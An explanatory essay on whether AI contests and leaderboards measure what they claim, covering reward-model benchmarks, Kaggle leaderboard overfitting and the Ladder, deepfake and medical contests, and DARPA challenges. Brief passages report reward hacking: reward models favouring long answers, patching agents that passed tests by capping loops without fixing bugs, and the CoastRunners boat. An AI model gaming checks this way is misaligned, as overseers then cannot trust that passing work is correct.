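Arena, which began as a research project, has become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts its revenue from paid evaluations at $100 million a year as of June 2026. Investors valued it at $3.1 billion that October, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena sells these evaluations to AI developers, among others, so it has a financial interest in staying on good terms with companies it ranks. This makes outside audits more important, though it isn't evidence that Arena favours those companies. Arena has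 made such audits easier by releasing its ranking code and part of its data.

### Whether good prediction makes a good training signal

Developers want to predict preferences largely so that they can train chatbots on the predictions. The Kaggle contests covered only the prediction step. Researchers have studied the training step using leaderboards that rank reward models by how often they pick the better answer.

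RewardBench 2 consists of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing would get 25 percent. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on the subject and following exact instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. In another category, each prompt has several right answers. If the question asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green. The best model that Malik and colleagues list averaged 84.1 percent, but got only 66.3 percent on exact instructions.

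RewardBench 2 then compared these scores with results from two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N sampling, a chatbot writes N answers and the reward model picks one to show the user. Higher leaderboard scores were associated with clearly better results in this use. The second use was reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm. Nine of the stronger reward models differed by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 (49.8 to 68.5), but the chatbots trained with them differed by only about one point in their average on other tests (59.5 to 60.7).

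Earlier studies fit this pattern. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its own test also did better at best-of-N sampling in mathematics and programming. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse chatbots when used for training.

The likely reason is that best-of-N sampling only chooses among answers the chatbot would have written anyway, which is close to what the leaderboard tests, while reinforcement learning changes the chatbot and therefore the answers the reward model has to score. If the reward model slightly overrates long answers, training can produce longer and longer ones, far from anything in the test. A related problem occurred on a smaller scale in Minecraft, where NotYourRL's reward model was over 80 percent accurate but useless for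 training.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's score can matter less than whether it comes from the same family as the chatbot it trains. A mismatch can make the results much worse, so they advise against simply picking the top reward model on the leaderboard. By the same reasoning, a developer with a Llama chatbot should hesitate to train it with the 2024 Kaggle winner, a Gemma model, however well it predicts votes.

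A contest could test the training signal directly by using each entry to train a copy of the same chatbot and asking people to compare the results. This would cost far more than computing a log loss, so organisers could probably afford it only for a handful of finalists. They would also need to repeat the test with two or three chatbots from different families, or the prize might go to the reward model that happened to suit the one chatbot used.

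## Whether leaderboard scores hold up on new data

A high score on a contest's leaderboard can mislead in two ways. One is leaderboard overfitting, where programs do worse on fresh items of the same kind. The other, which can be called task mismatch, occurs when programs do just as well on fresh items of the same kind, but those items poorly represent the problem the organisers wanted to solve. Suppose a contest tests spam filters on 500 emails from one office. An overfitted filter would do worse on the next 500 emails from that office. With a task mismatch, the filter would keep working there but fail at another office that gets different spam.

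Large Kaggle contests show surprisingly little overfitting. Task mismatch has been a much bigger problem, and a hidden test set doesn't reveal it if the hidden items come from the same source as the public ones.

### Public and private test sets

Kaggle's usual format makes overfitting fairly easy to measure. The organisers publish training examples with the answers and test examples without them, and entrants submit predictions for the whole test set. Kaggle has already split that set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard, and a private part, used for the final rankings, without telling anyone which examples are in which.

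Because the split is random, an entry should score about equally well on both parts unless its builders used the public scores to develop it. The gap between the two scores is therefore a noisy estimate of overfitting.

Every public score reveals a little about the hidden answers. If a team changes one prediction from "yes" to "no" and its accuracy goes up, the answer to that item is "no". A team could work out every answer in the public part of the test set this way, using one submission per item.

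### Climbing the leaderboard with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a faster attack, which requires no knowledge of the subject at all. For a contest with yes-or-no answers, it goes like this:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50 percent on the public leaderboard.
3. For each test item, take a majority vote among the kept lists, and submit the result.

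If the public part has 10,000 items, a random list gets 5,000 of them right on average, with a standard deviation of 50. The lists that score above 5,000 get about 5,040 right on average, because the mean of the upper half of a bell curve is 0.8 standard deviations above the centre. So each answer in a kept list has a 50.4 percent chance of being right if its item is in the public part.

Now take 400 kept lists and look at one public item. On average 201.6 of the lists have it right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right when more than 200 do, and 200 is 0.16 standard deviations below the average, so this happens about 56 percent of the time. For k kept lists and n public items, as long as k is much smaller than n, the public accuracy is roughly

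accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k / n)

With k = 400 and n = 10,000, this again gives about 56 percent. The same submission is still right only half the time on the private items, because none of the scores contained any information about those items.

Half of the random lists score below 50 percent, so the attacker needs about 800 submissions to keep 400. In *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) reverses every answer in the low-scoring lists instead of discarding them, which makes them high-scoring. In Zheng's simulation with only 1,000 public items, the attack reached about 80 percent within 1,000 submissions.

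Honest teams can accidentally do something similar to submitting random answers. A team might try fifty small changes to its model, keep the twenty that raised the public score, and combine them. If some of those changes helped only by luck, the combined model will look better on the public leaderboard than it is. Limits on submissions help, since at five a day even Zheng's version would need 80 days to collect 400 lists.

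### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy, the Ladder, is to tell teams less. It works with errors, so lower is better:

1. The team submits an entry, and the organisers compute its error on the public items.
2. If this error beats the team's best published error by more than a fixed step, η, the leaderboard shows the new error, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise the leaderboard shows the old figure again.

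Suppose the step is one percentage point and a team's published error is 20 percent. An entry with an error of 19.6 percent leaves the published error unchanged, so the team can't tell whether the entry was slightly better or much worse. An entry with an error of 18.7 percent lowers the published error to 19 percent.

An error can only fall from 100 percent to zero, so with a one-point step there are at most about a hundred improvements to announce, however often the team submits. All the other submissions return a number the team already had. Blum and Hardt prove that for a suitable step, the published figure is very likely to be close to the true error of the team's best entry. The difference is at most a constant times

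(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

where k is now the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 hardly changes this figure, whereas the random attack does ten times as much damage to an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k) / n). Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, got closer to that limit with a randomised version, whose error shrinks roughly as 1/n^0.4.

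However, the guarantee is weak for contests of ordinary size. With 10,000 public items, 400 submissions and the best choice of step, the full formula guarantees with 95 percent confidence only that the leaderboard is within about 16 percentage points of the truth. The random attack would distort an ordinary leaderboard by only 6 points. The theorem has to hold for every possible strategy, so the Ladder does much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 public items, the Ladder's error stayed within what chance alone would produce.

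The Ladder also has two known weaknesses. Zheng points out that it tracks each account separately, so somebody who opens a new account for every submission faces an ordinary leaderboard. It can also fail badly on small test sets, which are common in medicine. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016), Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues simulated a contest with 120 patients, about 40 of them in the public part, and 1,000 measurements per patient, none of them truly related to the outcome.

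Chaibub Neto and colleagues describe an attacker who submits 1,000 models, each using one measurement, and notes which model last improved the leaderboard score. The attacker keeps that measurement, tries adding each of the others to it, and repeats. After ten rounds, the public error was about 0.4, although the model's true error was around 1, no better than predicting the average for everybody. The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, so an ordinary submission limit would stop it. For organisers who want to allow unlimited submissions, the researchers suggest drawing random samples from the public items, with repeats, and publishing the average score over those samples, which blurs the score enough to hide small lucky gains.

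Blum and Hardt also tried the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on judging the quality of photographs. The rankings barely changed, because the teams had hardly overfitted.

### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

That contest was typical. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In nearly every contest the two rose together, whereas with heavy overfitting the public scores would have kept rising while the private scores stayed flat.

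They examined 34 contests scored by plain accuracy in the most detail. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was under two percentage points, and private scores were higher about as often as public ones, which suggests chance. Five contests had larger gaps, and all five had something odd about their data:

- One, on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, had not split its test data in a properly random way.
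- One had about 4,000 test items, but they came from the brain recordings of only seven people.
- One had just 90 public test items.
- Two had private test sets of 209 and 100 items.

The builders of the best entries have usually paid the most attention to the leaderboard. Roelofs and colleagues found somewhat more overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point. In many contests the gaps were still larger than chance would predict, but with 200,000 test items, even a gap far too small to matter can be statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting.

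Blum and Hardt had offered one explanation four years earlier for why thousands of submissions do so little harm. A team that uses the leaderboard only to check whether its latest model is clearly better than its last is applying the Ladder's rule itself. The private test set probably helps too, because teams know that a lucky public score alone won't win the competition.

This is good evidence for the view, held by Donoho and by Kaggle's staff, that a referee with hidden data keeps a field honest. But Roelofs and colleagues compared two random halves of the same data. Their method can't detect a task mismatch, because a program that has learned a quirk of the whole dataset does equally well on both halves. They say that a change in the kind of data may be a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

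### Small test sets and lucky winners

Test sets in medical imaging contests are often so small that a team can win by luck, even if nobody overfits. Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018), in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, reviewed 150 contests with a total of 549 tasks. The median task had 20 test cases.

Most of the tasks involved segmentation, which means outlining something in a scan, such as an organ or a tumour. For all the segmentation tasks of 2015, Maier-Hein and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the test cases, allowing the same case to be drawn more than once, and recomputed the ranking each time. When they scored entries by how much the program's outline overlapped with the expert's, the original winner reliably kept first place in only 21 percent of tasks. When they used the greatest distance between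 the two outlines, the figure was 11 percent. In some contests, leaving out a single scan changed the winner.

The choice of measure also affected rankings. The greatest distance depends on the single worst point, so some organisers ignore the worst 5 percent of distances. In one task, this small change moved an entry from last of ten to first. Where several experts had outlined the same scans, switching from one expert's outlines to another's changed the ranking in 15 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the measure.

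Kaggle's medical contests are larger, but the differences between their top entries are tiny. *Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) looked at eight of them and compared the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top tenth with how much scores typically shifted between the public and private test sets. In five contests the typical shift was larger than the lead, so a hospital could have picked almost any entry from the top tenth and expected similar results. In a sixth, on finding collapsed lungs in X-rays, entries did worse on the private set by more than the winner's lead. Only the other two contests had winners that were clearly better than the rest of the top tenth.

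A program that clearly wins a medical imaging competition may still be of little use to doctors. Varoquaux and Cheplygina describe chest X-ray collections in which some patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest to treat it. A program that learns to spot drains will score well on both public and private images but be useless for undiagnosed patients. Photographs of skin lesions have a similar problem, because dermatologists sometimes draw marks next to suspicious lesions.

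### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2019 and 2020 is unusually informative because its organisers hid two kinds of test data. A deepfake is a video in which software has replaced or altered somebody's face. Facebook, now Meta, and its partners hired thousands of actors, produced more than 100,000 real and faked training clips, and offered $1 million in prizes. The contest drew 2,114 teams on Kaggle.

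Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the best program on the public test set was right 82.56 percent of the time, while the best on the private test set was right 65.18 percent of the time. These were different programs, so the 17-point gap does not show how much any single program's score fell. A later Meta page (2020) calls the lower figure average precision, which is a different measure. The five winners had ranked 4th, 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th on the public leaderboard.

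This was mostly not leaderboard overfitting, although it looks like it. According to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), half of the private test set's 10,000 clips came from the same production process as the training data, with new actors and some new disturbances, such as a filter that gave people a dog's nose and ears. The other half were real and fake videos from the internet. The table gives the log loss on each half, where lower is better and a program that always answers "50 percent" scores 0.69.

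| Final place | Team | Public place | New contest-made clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 2 | WM | 37 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | NTechLab | 6 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 4 | Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| 5 | The Medics | 17 | 0.22 | 0.66 |

The programs did very well on new contest-made clips with actors they had never seen, which suggests they weren't badly overfitted to the public clips. They failed on videos from other sources, where the winners did hardly better than making no guess at all.

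Among all the entries, those that did better on contest-made clips also tended to do better on internet clips. NTechLab had the best score of the top five on contest-made clips and the worst on internet clips, but this doesn't mean skill at one hurts the other. The final score averaged the two halves, so a team that was weak on one had to be strong on the other to finish in the top five.

Given one random fake and one random genuine clip from the internet, the best programs rated the fake as more suspicious 73 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Log loss severely penalizes confident wrong answers, so a program can rank videos fairly well and still score badly if its probabilities are too extreme. Making those probabilities less extreme could improve the score even if the program learned nothing new about faces.

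The contest also differed from practical use in its share of fakes. Half of its test clips were fake, while the organisers think the share in real traffic may be below one in a million. Suppose a website receives ten million videos, ten of them fake, and runs a detector that catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine videos. The detector finds nine fakes and raises about 100,000 false alarms.

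Later tests found the same weakness. *DFGC 2021* (2021), the report on another deepfake contest, says the top two programs from Facebook's challenge did even worse on the new contest's clips than on internet videos. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested freely available detectors on deepfakes that people had shared during 2024. The detectors' scores for telling fake from real, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, were 45 to 50 percent lower than on academic datasets, and many detectors did no better than guessing.

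Part of this gap seems to come from careless training rather than from the methods themselves. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) chose training settings more carefully for one of the simple methods that had done badly on the 2024 material. Its accuracy rose by 18 points to 81 percent, close to the 82 percent of the best commercial detector.

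### Scores change, but rankings often survive

People choosing between methods care more about which one is better than about the exact score. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt, who co-wrote the Ladder paper, argues that rankings are the main benchmark result that can carry over to other settings.

His chief example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for a yearly contest from 2010 and as a standard test long after. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't carry over to other collections, even similar ones. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and programs lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on it. But the programs that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too.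 Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web images made as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era network designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

This supports Donoho's claim that common tasks move whole fields forward. It also partly fits the deepfake contest, where results on the two kinds of video were related across all entries. But the order among the winners did not reliably predict which would do best on internet clips, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina found a similar problem with small leads. Rankings seem to carry over to new data when the differences in score are large, but the top five scores in a contest are often too close for that.

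Hardt thinks that language models have made rankings less dependable, since one model may beat another only because it was trained on more material like the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific examples before comparing them. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, and adding a few weak models can then change the order at the top. BASALT's normalised scores carry the same risk because they depend on the whole group of entries.

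### What Netflix, Kaggle and ImageNet left behind

The Netflix Prize is the standard example of a contest whose winning entry went unused. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' ratings with 10 percent less error than its own system. The winners reached the target on hidden ratings by blending hundreds of models. In 2012, the Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico wrote on the company's blog that the extra accuracy had not seemed worth the engineering work needed to deploy the new methods. By then Netflix had also moved from mailing DVDs to streaming, where it could see what people watched, and predicted ratings mattered less.

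The final blend in the Netflix contest did predict ratings better, and nobody had overfitted, but the contest hadn't measured the cost of running the blend or the value of a slightly better prediction. Netflix did use two simpler methods that contestants had developed about two years before the contest was won. One of them, matrix factorisation, describes each film and each customer by a short list of numbers, then predicts a rating by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. It became a standard technique for making recommendations.

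Gradient boosting is probably the clearest case of a method that spread through Kaggle. It builds a series of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The statistician Jerome Friedman published it in 2001, nine years before Kaggle's first contest, but thousands of people learned from the contests how well it worked. Chen and Guestrin, who wrote the popular XGBoost version, reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions on Kaggle's blog in 2015 used their program.

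Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, examined ten Kaggle contests on tabular data. They reimplemented one expert solution for each, and in five of these the best single model had been a form of gradient boosting. The experts had prepared the data by hand, for example by combining columns or counting how often a value appears. When every model received the prepared data, the differences between the best models shrank and their order changed considerably.

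A typical winning entry therefore combines a general tool with a good deal of task-specific engineering, much as GoUp combined a pretrained Minecraft network with its building scripts. Other people can reuse the tool without the task-specific engineering. Entrants can also apply their skill at preparing data by hand to the next dataset, even though the particular columns are not useful there.

In six of the ten contests, the experts' preparation also drew on the test items. Kaggle's format makes this possible because entrants can download all the test items without the answers. Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent this, since its items are in the same download. Some real users could do the same, but a bank that has to judge each payment as it arrives can't look at next month's payments first.

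ImageNet had the largest effect. In the 2012 contest, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. A neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Most computer vision researchers switched to such networks within a few years. The contest was only partly responsible, since the basic design dated from the 1980s and the winners also needed fast graphics processors. But it supplied more than a million labelled training images and a comparison that sceptics found hard to dismiss.

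Unlike the leads in most of the medical contests, the 11-point lead on a very large test set was far too big for luck or tuning to explain. The network also learned its own features from the images, while its rivals used hand-designed features, so other researchers could retrain it for new tasks with little change.

### Which failure threatens human-feedback contests more

Contests to predict chatbot votes resemble other Kaggle contests. The 2024 contest had 25,000 hidden conversations, more than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues recommend, so its final scores should hold up well on new votes from the same site. It is less clear whether a program that predicts those votes is good for training a chatbot.

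BASALT-style contests, where people judge every entry, can still encourage overfitting even though they allow few submissions. The risk depends on the number of submissions relative to the amount of test data, and human judging is so expensive that test data is scarce too. Suppose a team tries ten equally good agents, and judges compare each of them 50 times with a fixed opponent of the same quality. On average, the luckiest agent will win about 61 percent of its comparisons. The team may then spend its last month improving that agent, even though it is no better than the other nine. BASALT's unreliable public leaderboard made this risk worse.

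The organisers' conclusions are safer if they judge the final entries afresh, because the lucky agent then drops back to about 50 percent and only its team loses out. Companies that publish the best of many variants on Chatbot Arena initially avoid this check. Luck was the bigger statistical danger in BASALT, as it was in the medical contests, because BASALT's judges saw each agent in only a few worlds.

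Task mismatch, where a contest rewards something other than what its organisers want to study, is the more serious threat to what a contest on human feedback can teach. GoUp's house-building script won in worlds the team had never seen and still worked when researchers reran it in 2026, which is an excellent result by Kaggle's standards. But the organisers wanted to know how well machines can learn what people want, and the script had learned almost nothing about that. Testing it in more hidden worlds with more judges would only have confirmed that it builds good houses.

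The same applies to the judges who give the feedback. New judges from the same online marketplace will probably share the first group's habits, such as deciding after a few minutes of video. If the two groups agreed, that would show the ranking is stable, but someone who had to live in the village might still prefer a different house. The deepfake organisers discovered their mismatch only because half of their private test set came from outside the contest. The equivalent for BASALT would have been a fifth task that no entrant knew about, with new demonstrations and a fixed time for retraining.

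## What the DARPA challenges left behind

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has built several large contests around goals as clear as getting a car across a finish line. People can't disagree about whether a car has finished the way they can about whether a waterfall is beautiful. The oldest of these contests took place more than twenty years ago, so we can follow what companies and researchers later did with the results.

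### The driverless races of 2004, 2005 and 2007

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle was fastest over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started. The best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered a little over seven miles before it got stuck on an embankment. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005, over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, and all but one of the 23 starters got farther than the best vehicle of 2004. Stanford's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours.

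The rules left out much of what makes driving hard. According to Thrun in *Stanley*, each car received a list of 2,935 points along the route, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor, which varied from 3 to 30 metres. The cars didn't have to plan a route, so the race mainly tested whether they could find the road and avoid obstacles at speed. The course also had no moving obstacles, according to Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009) in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*. They add that nobody could drive it beforehand, so it worked like a private test set.

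Stanley learned partly from people. Its lasers could detect obstacles about 22 metres ahead, which was enough for driving at up to 25 miles an hour. To find drivable ground farther ahead, the software learned the colours of a patch that the lasers had found to be clear, then looked for the same colours farther up the road in the camera image. The team set the laser system's thresholds for what counted as an obstacle using a simple kind of demonstration. A person drove the car, and the software labelled the ground under the wheels as safe and a strip on either side as unsafe. Some of those strips were drivable, but the labels took almost no effort to produce and were good enough to learn from.

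DARPA didn't care how the cars learned, and the winning car, Stanley, learned partly from demonstrations. Programmers wrote its planning by hand, which makes it a hybrid like KAIROS's agent. The result therefore contrasts only partly with BASALT's, where the organisers wanted to encourage learning from demonstrations but teams with scripts took first place.

Carnegie Mellon's two cars came second and third, 11 and 20 minutes behind Stanley. The slower one repeatedly lost engine power during the race, and the team didn't trace the fault to a small electronic filter until 2017. So the result is strong evidence that both teams' software could drive a car across a desert, but only weak evidence that Stanford's was better.

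The Urban Challenge of November 2007 added traffic. On a closed air base in California, the cars had to obey traffic law, take turns at junctions, merge and park among other robots and human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists finished. Carnegie Mellon's Boss won $2 million, and Stanford's Junior came second. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, describes three layers in Boss's planning: one chose which streets to take, one decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction, and one picked the exact path around obstacles. The team built all this from scratch for the contest and retested it constantly. According to the trade magazine Electronic Design, team members credited their win to a program that animated what the car had sensed on each run, which helped them work out what had gone wrong.

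### What the car industry took from the races

The challenges' influence is easiest to trace through the people who took part. Google started its driverless car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon. *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker et al., 2008) lists Dmitri Dolgov and Jesse Levinson among its authors. Dolgov became co-chief executive of Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, and Levinson co-founded the robotaxi company Zoox. From the Carnegie Mellon side, Urmson and Drew Bagnell helped found Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, and Dave Ferguson co-founded the delivery company Nuro. Bryan Salesky co-founded Argo AI, which closed in 2022. It is striking that so many founders of one industry had worked on just two teams. Still, this list overstates the effect of the races, because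 talented roboticists would presumably have had good careers anyway.

The cars' main sensor is the clearest case of a product made because of the contest. David Hall, whose company Velodyne made loudspeakers, entered the desert races and was dissatisfied with the lasers on sale, which scanned only a single line. He built a spinning unit with 64 lasers that mapped the car's whole surroundings several times a second, and sold it to other teams. Five of the six finishers in 2007 carried one, and so did Google's early cars. Waymo later designed its own, but laser sensors that map the whole scene became standard on most driverless cars.

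The software from the challenges survives mostly as ideas. Junior's planner for parking and tight turns used hybrid A*. Ordinary A* looks for the shortest path between squares on a grid, which can produce corners that no car can take. Hybrid A* also records the car's exact position and heading within each square and only considers moves that the steering allows, so the car can drive the path. Programmers still use it for parking, but neural networks replaced most of the perception software after 2012.

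### The Robotics Challenge of 2015

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, DARPA asked for robots that could work in a disaster zone while their operators stayed somewhere safe. MIT, which entered a Boston Dynamics humanoid robot, describes the goal as useful work with minimal remote guidance. At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. The organisers weakened the radio link for much of the run.

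Scores rose sharply between the 2013 trials and the 2015 finals, although the rules had become harder. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that three of 16 teams won more than half the points in 2013, and ten of 23 did in 2015. The South Korean institute KAIST won the finals with a robot that could kneel and roll on wheels. Shieber might have called the wheels a shortcut that wins the contest without advancing the research, but a robot that can roll to a valve would presumably still be useful to a rescue worker.

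The public mostly remembers the falls. Robots fell at the door, on the rubble and while climbing out of the car, and only one, Carnegie Mellon's CHIMP, got back up without help. Scores can't explain a fall, so in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues asked the teams what had caused their errors and how autonomous their robots had been. A later version, *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals* (Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues, 2018), concludes that the most cost-effective way to improve the robots' performance was to reduce operator mistakes, for instance through more practice. The reports were voluntary, and a team may find it easier to admit an operator's mistake than a bad design.

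The ranking was also a poor measure of reliability. DARPA counted the better of each team's two runs and broke ties by time. Atkeson's team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, was the only one to try every task without falling or needing somebody to step in, and it finished seventh. CHIMP led after the first day with a perfect score, but two faster robots overtook it on the second. The score did not distinguish a robot that opened a door by itself from one whose operator guided each movement of its hand.

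Rescue services appear not to have adopted any of the robots, but some of the software remained in use. DARPA paid for a major expansion of Gazebo, a free robot simulator, so that teams could compete in simulation first, and many researchers still use it. MIT's team relied on Drake, a toolbox for planning and controlling a robot's movements, which the Toyota Research Institute has since helped to develop. The humanoids that companies are now trying out in factories draw more on later advances in electric motors and in training by simulated trial and error than on the challenges.

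### Finding and fixing software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to 2025. Entrants built systems to find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA put the total prize money at more than $29 million, including $8.5 million in the final. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on copies of real open-source programs into which the organisers had inserted flaws.

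A system could earn up to two points for proving a flaw with an input that made the program misbehave, usually by crashing. It could earn up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late answers earned less, and a low share of correct answers reduced a team's score.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, and patched 43, or 68 percent. (Many reports still give the total as 70, which DARPA has corrected.) In the semifinal a year earlier, the rates were 37 and 25 percent. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. Engineers later reproduced 27, but Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, notes that some didn't qualify as security problems. For example, one project's documentation warns users to expect errors of any type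 when it processes a file, so an error there is not a vulnerability.

DARPA's best-known figure is a cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any single success, whether a proof, a patch, a verdict on a bug report or a correct grouping of these. It gives total spending on computing and language models as $359,000. At $152 each, that is about 2,400 successes, so the count must include the same flaws many times. DARPA counted 72 different flaws, planted and real, which makes the cost about $5,000 per flaw. That may still be cheap for a security audit, though it leaves out the cost of two years of engineering.

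### What decided the final

Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won with 393 points to the runner-up's 219. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) attribute the win mainly to stability. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through the final, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. The group includes members of Team Atlanta and other finalists, but their explanation gives little credit to any team's algorithms. Theori, in third place, would have come second without its penalty for wrong answers.

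Zhang and colleagues also tried basic tools on the same 63 planted flaws. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until something crashes, found 34 of them under ideal conditions, and a simple patching agent fixed about as many. They estimate that a system that only ran such tools, but ran them reliably for the whole final, would have finished in the top three. But the entrants found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, mostly because language models could read the code and work out what kind of input would trigger them. The contest did therefore produce evidence about methods, though the ranking doesn't show it.

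Even here, automatic checks could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues had two people review patches that had passed every automatic test. The reviewers found that 20 of 53 patches from one basic agent and 26 of 57 from another were faulty. If a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, an agent might cap the number of rounds without correcting the mistake that caused the loop. The boat in CoastRunners similarly scored well without doing what people wanted.

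### Adoption by late 2026

All seven finalists released their systems as open source, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud setup that no longer existed after the final. The verdict is a little harsh, since three teams did release standalone versions, and it comes from people offering a replacement. Their framework, OSS-CRS, runs such systems on ordinary machines, and they used it to run the winner's system on eight projects, where it found ten previously unknown flaws. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced in April that the Open Source Security Foundation was taking in the framework.

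DARPA also set aside $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take an interest. Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them, and Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had to build an entirely new system to examine medical devices. The teams also had to make their systems write reports for people, because the contest had required only data that a scoring program could process.

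People probably carried the most from the contest into later work, as they had with the cars. Several members of Team Atlanta moved to Microsoft and worked on a flaw-finding system called MDASH, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) credits with helping to find 16 flaws in Windows. Taesoo Kim, who moved with them, says in Microsoft's *From research to reality* that lessons from the contest influenced everything the group has done there. MDASH uses more than 100 AI agents, each with a narrow job, such as looking for one type of flaw. But Kim also says a general model without such specialisation catches more than half the flaws, mostly the shallower ones.

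General-purpose models have meanwhile become very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that on one academic test, language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026. Anthropic's own project, Glasswing, had turned up 37,966 possible flaws by November, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. The bottleneck is now checking and fixing them:

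| Source of the findings | Flaws | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain (a finalist's system) | 62 | 36 |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 9 |
| Anthropic's Glasswing | 5,276 | 217 |

The Glasswing row covers only flaws listed as real and distinct in Anthropic's public ledger. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic in one respect, because most of the ledger's entries were added since September and maintainers have had little time to act on them. But some of the reports were poor. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of the 45 reports Glasswing sent and judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

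The contest's organisers may have foreseen this when they made a patch worth three times as much as a proof. Microsoft has also moved towards fewer and better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot of MDASH that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Would it have happened without the prizes?

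Research on driverless cars was well under way by 2004. *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, by Campbell, How and Murray, who took part in the 2007 race, describes rapid progress over 30 years. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan steered itself for about 98 percent of a trip across the United States, while people worked the pedals. An earlier van from the same university had learned to steer by behavioural cloning. Even without the DARPA challenges, somebody would surely have built a car that could cross a desert.

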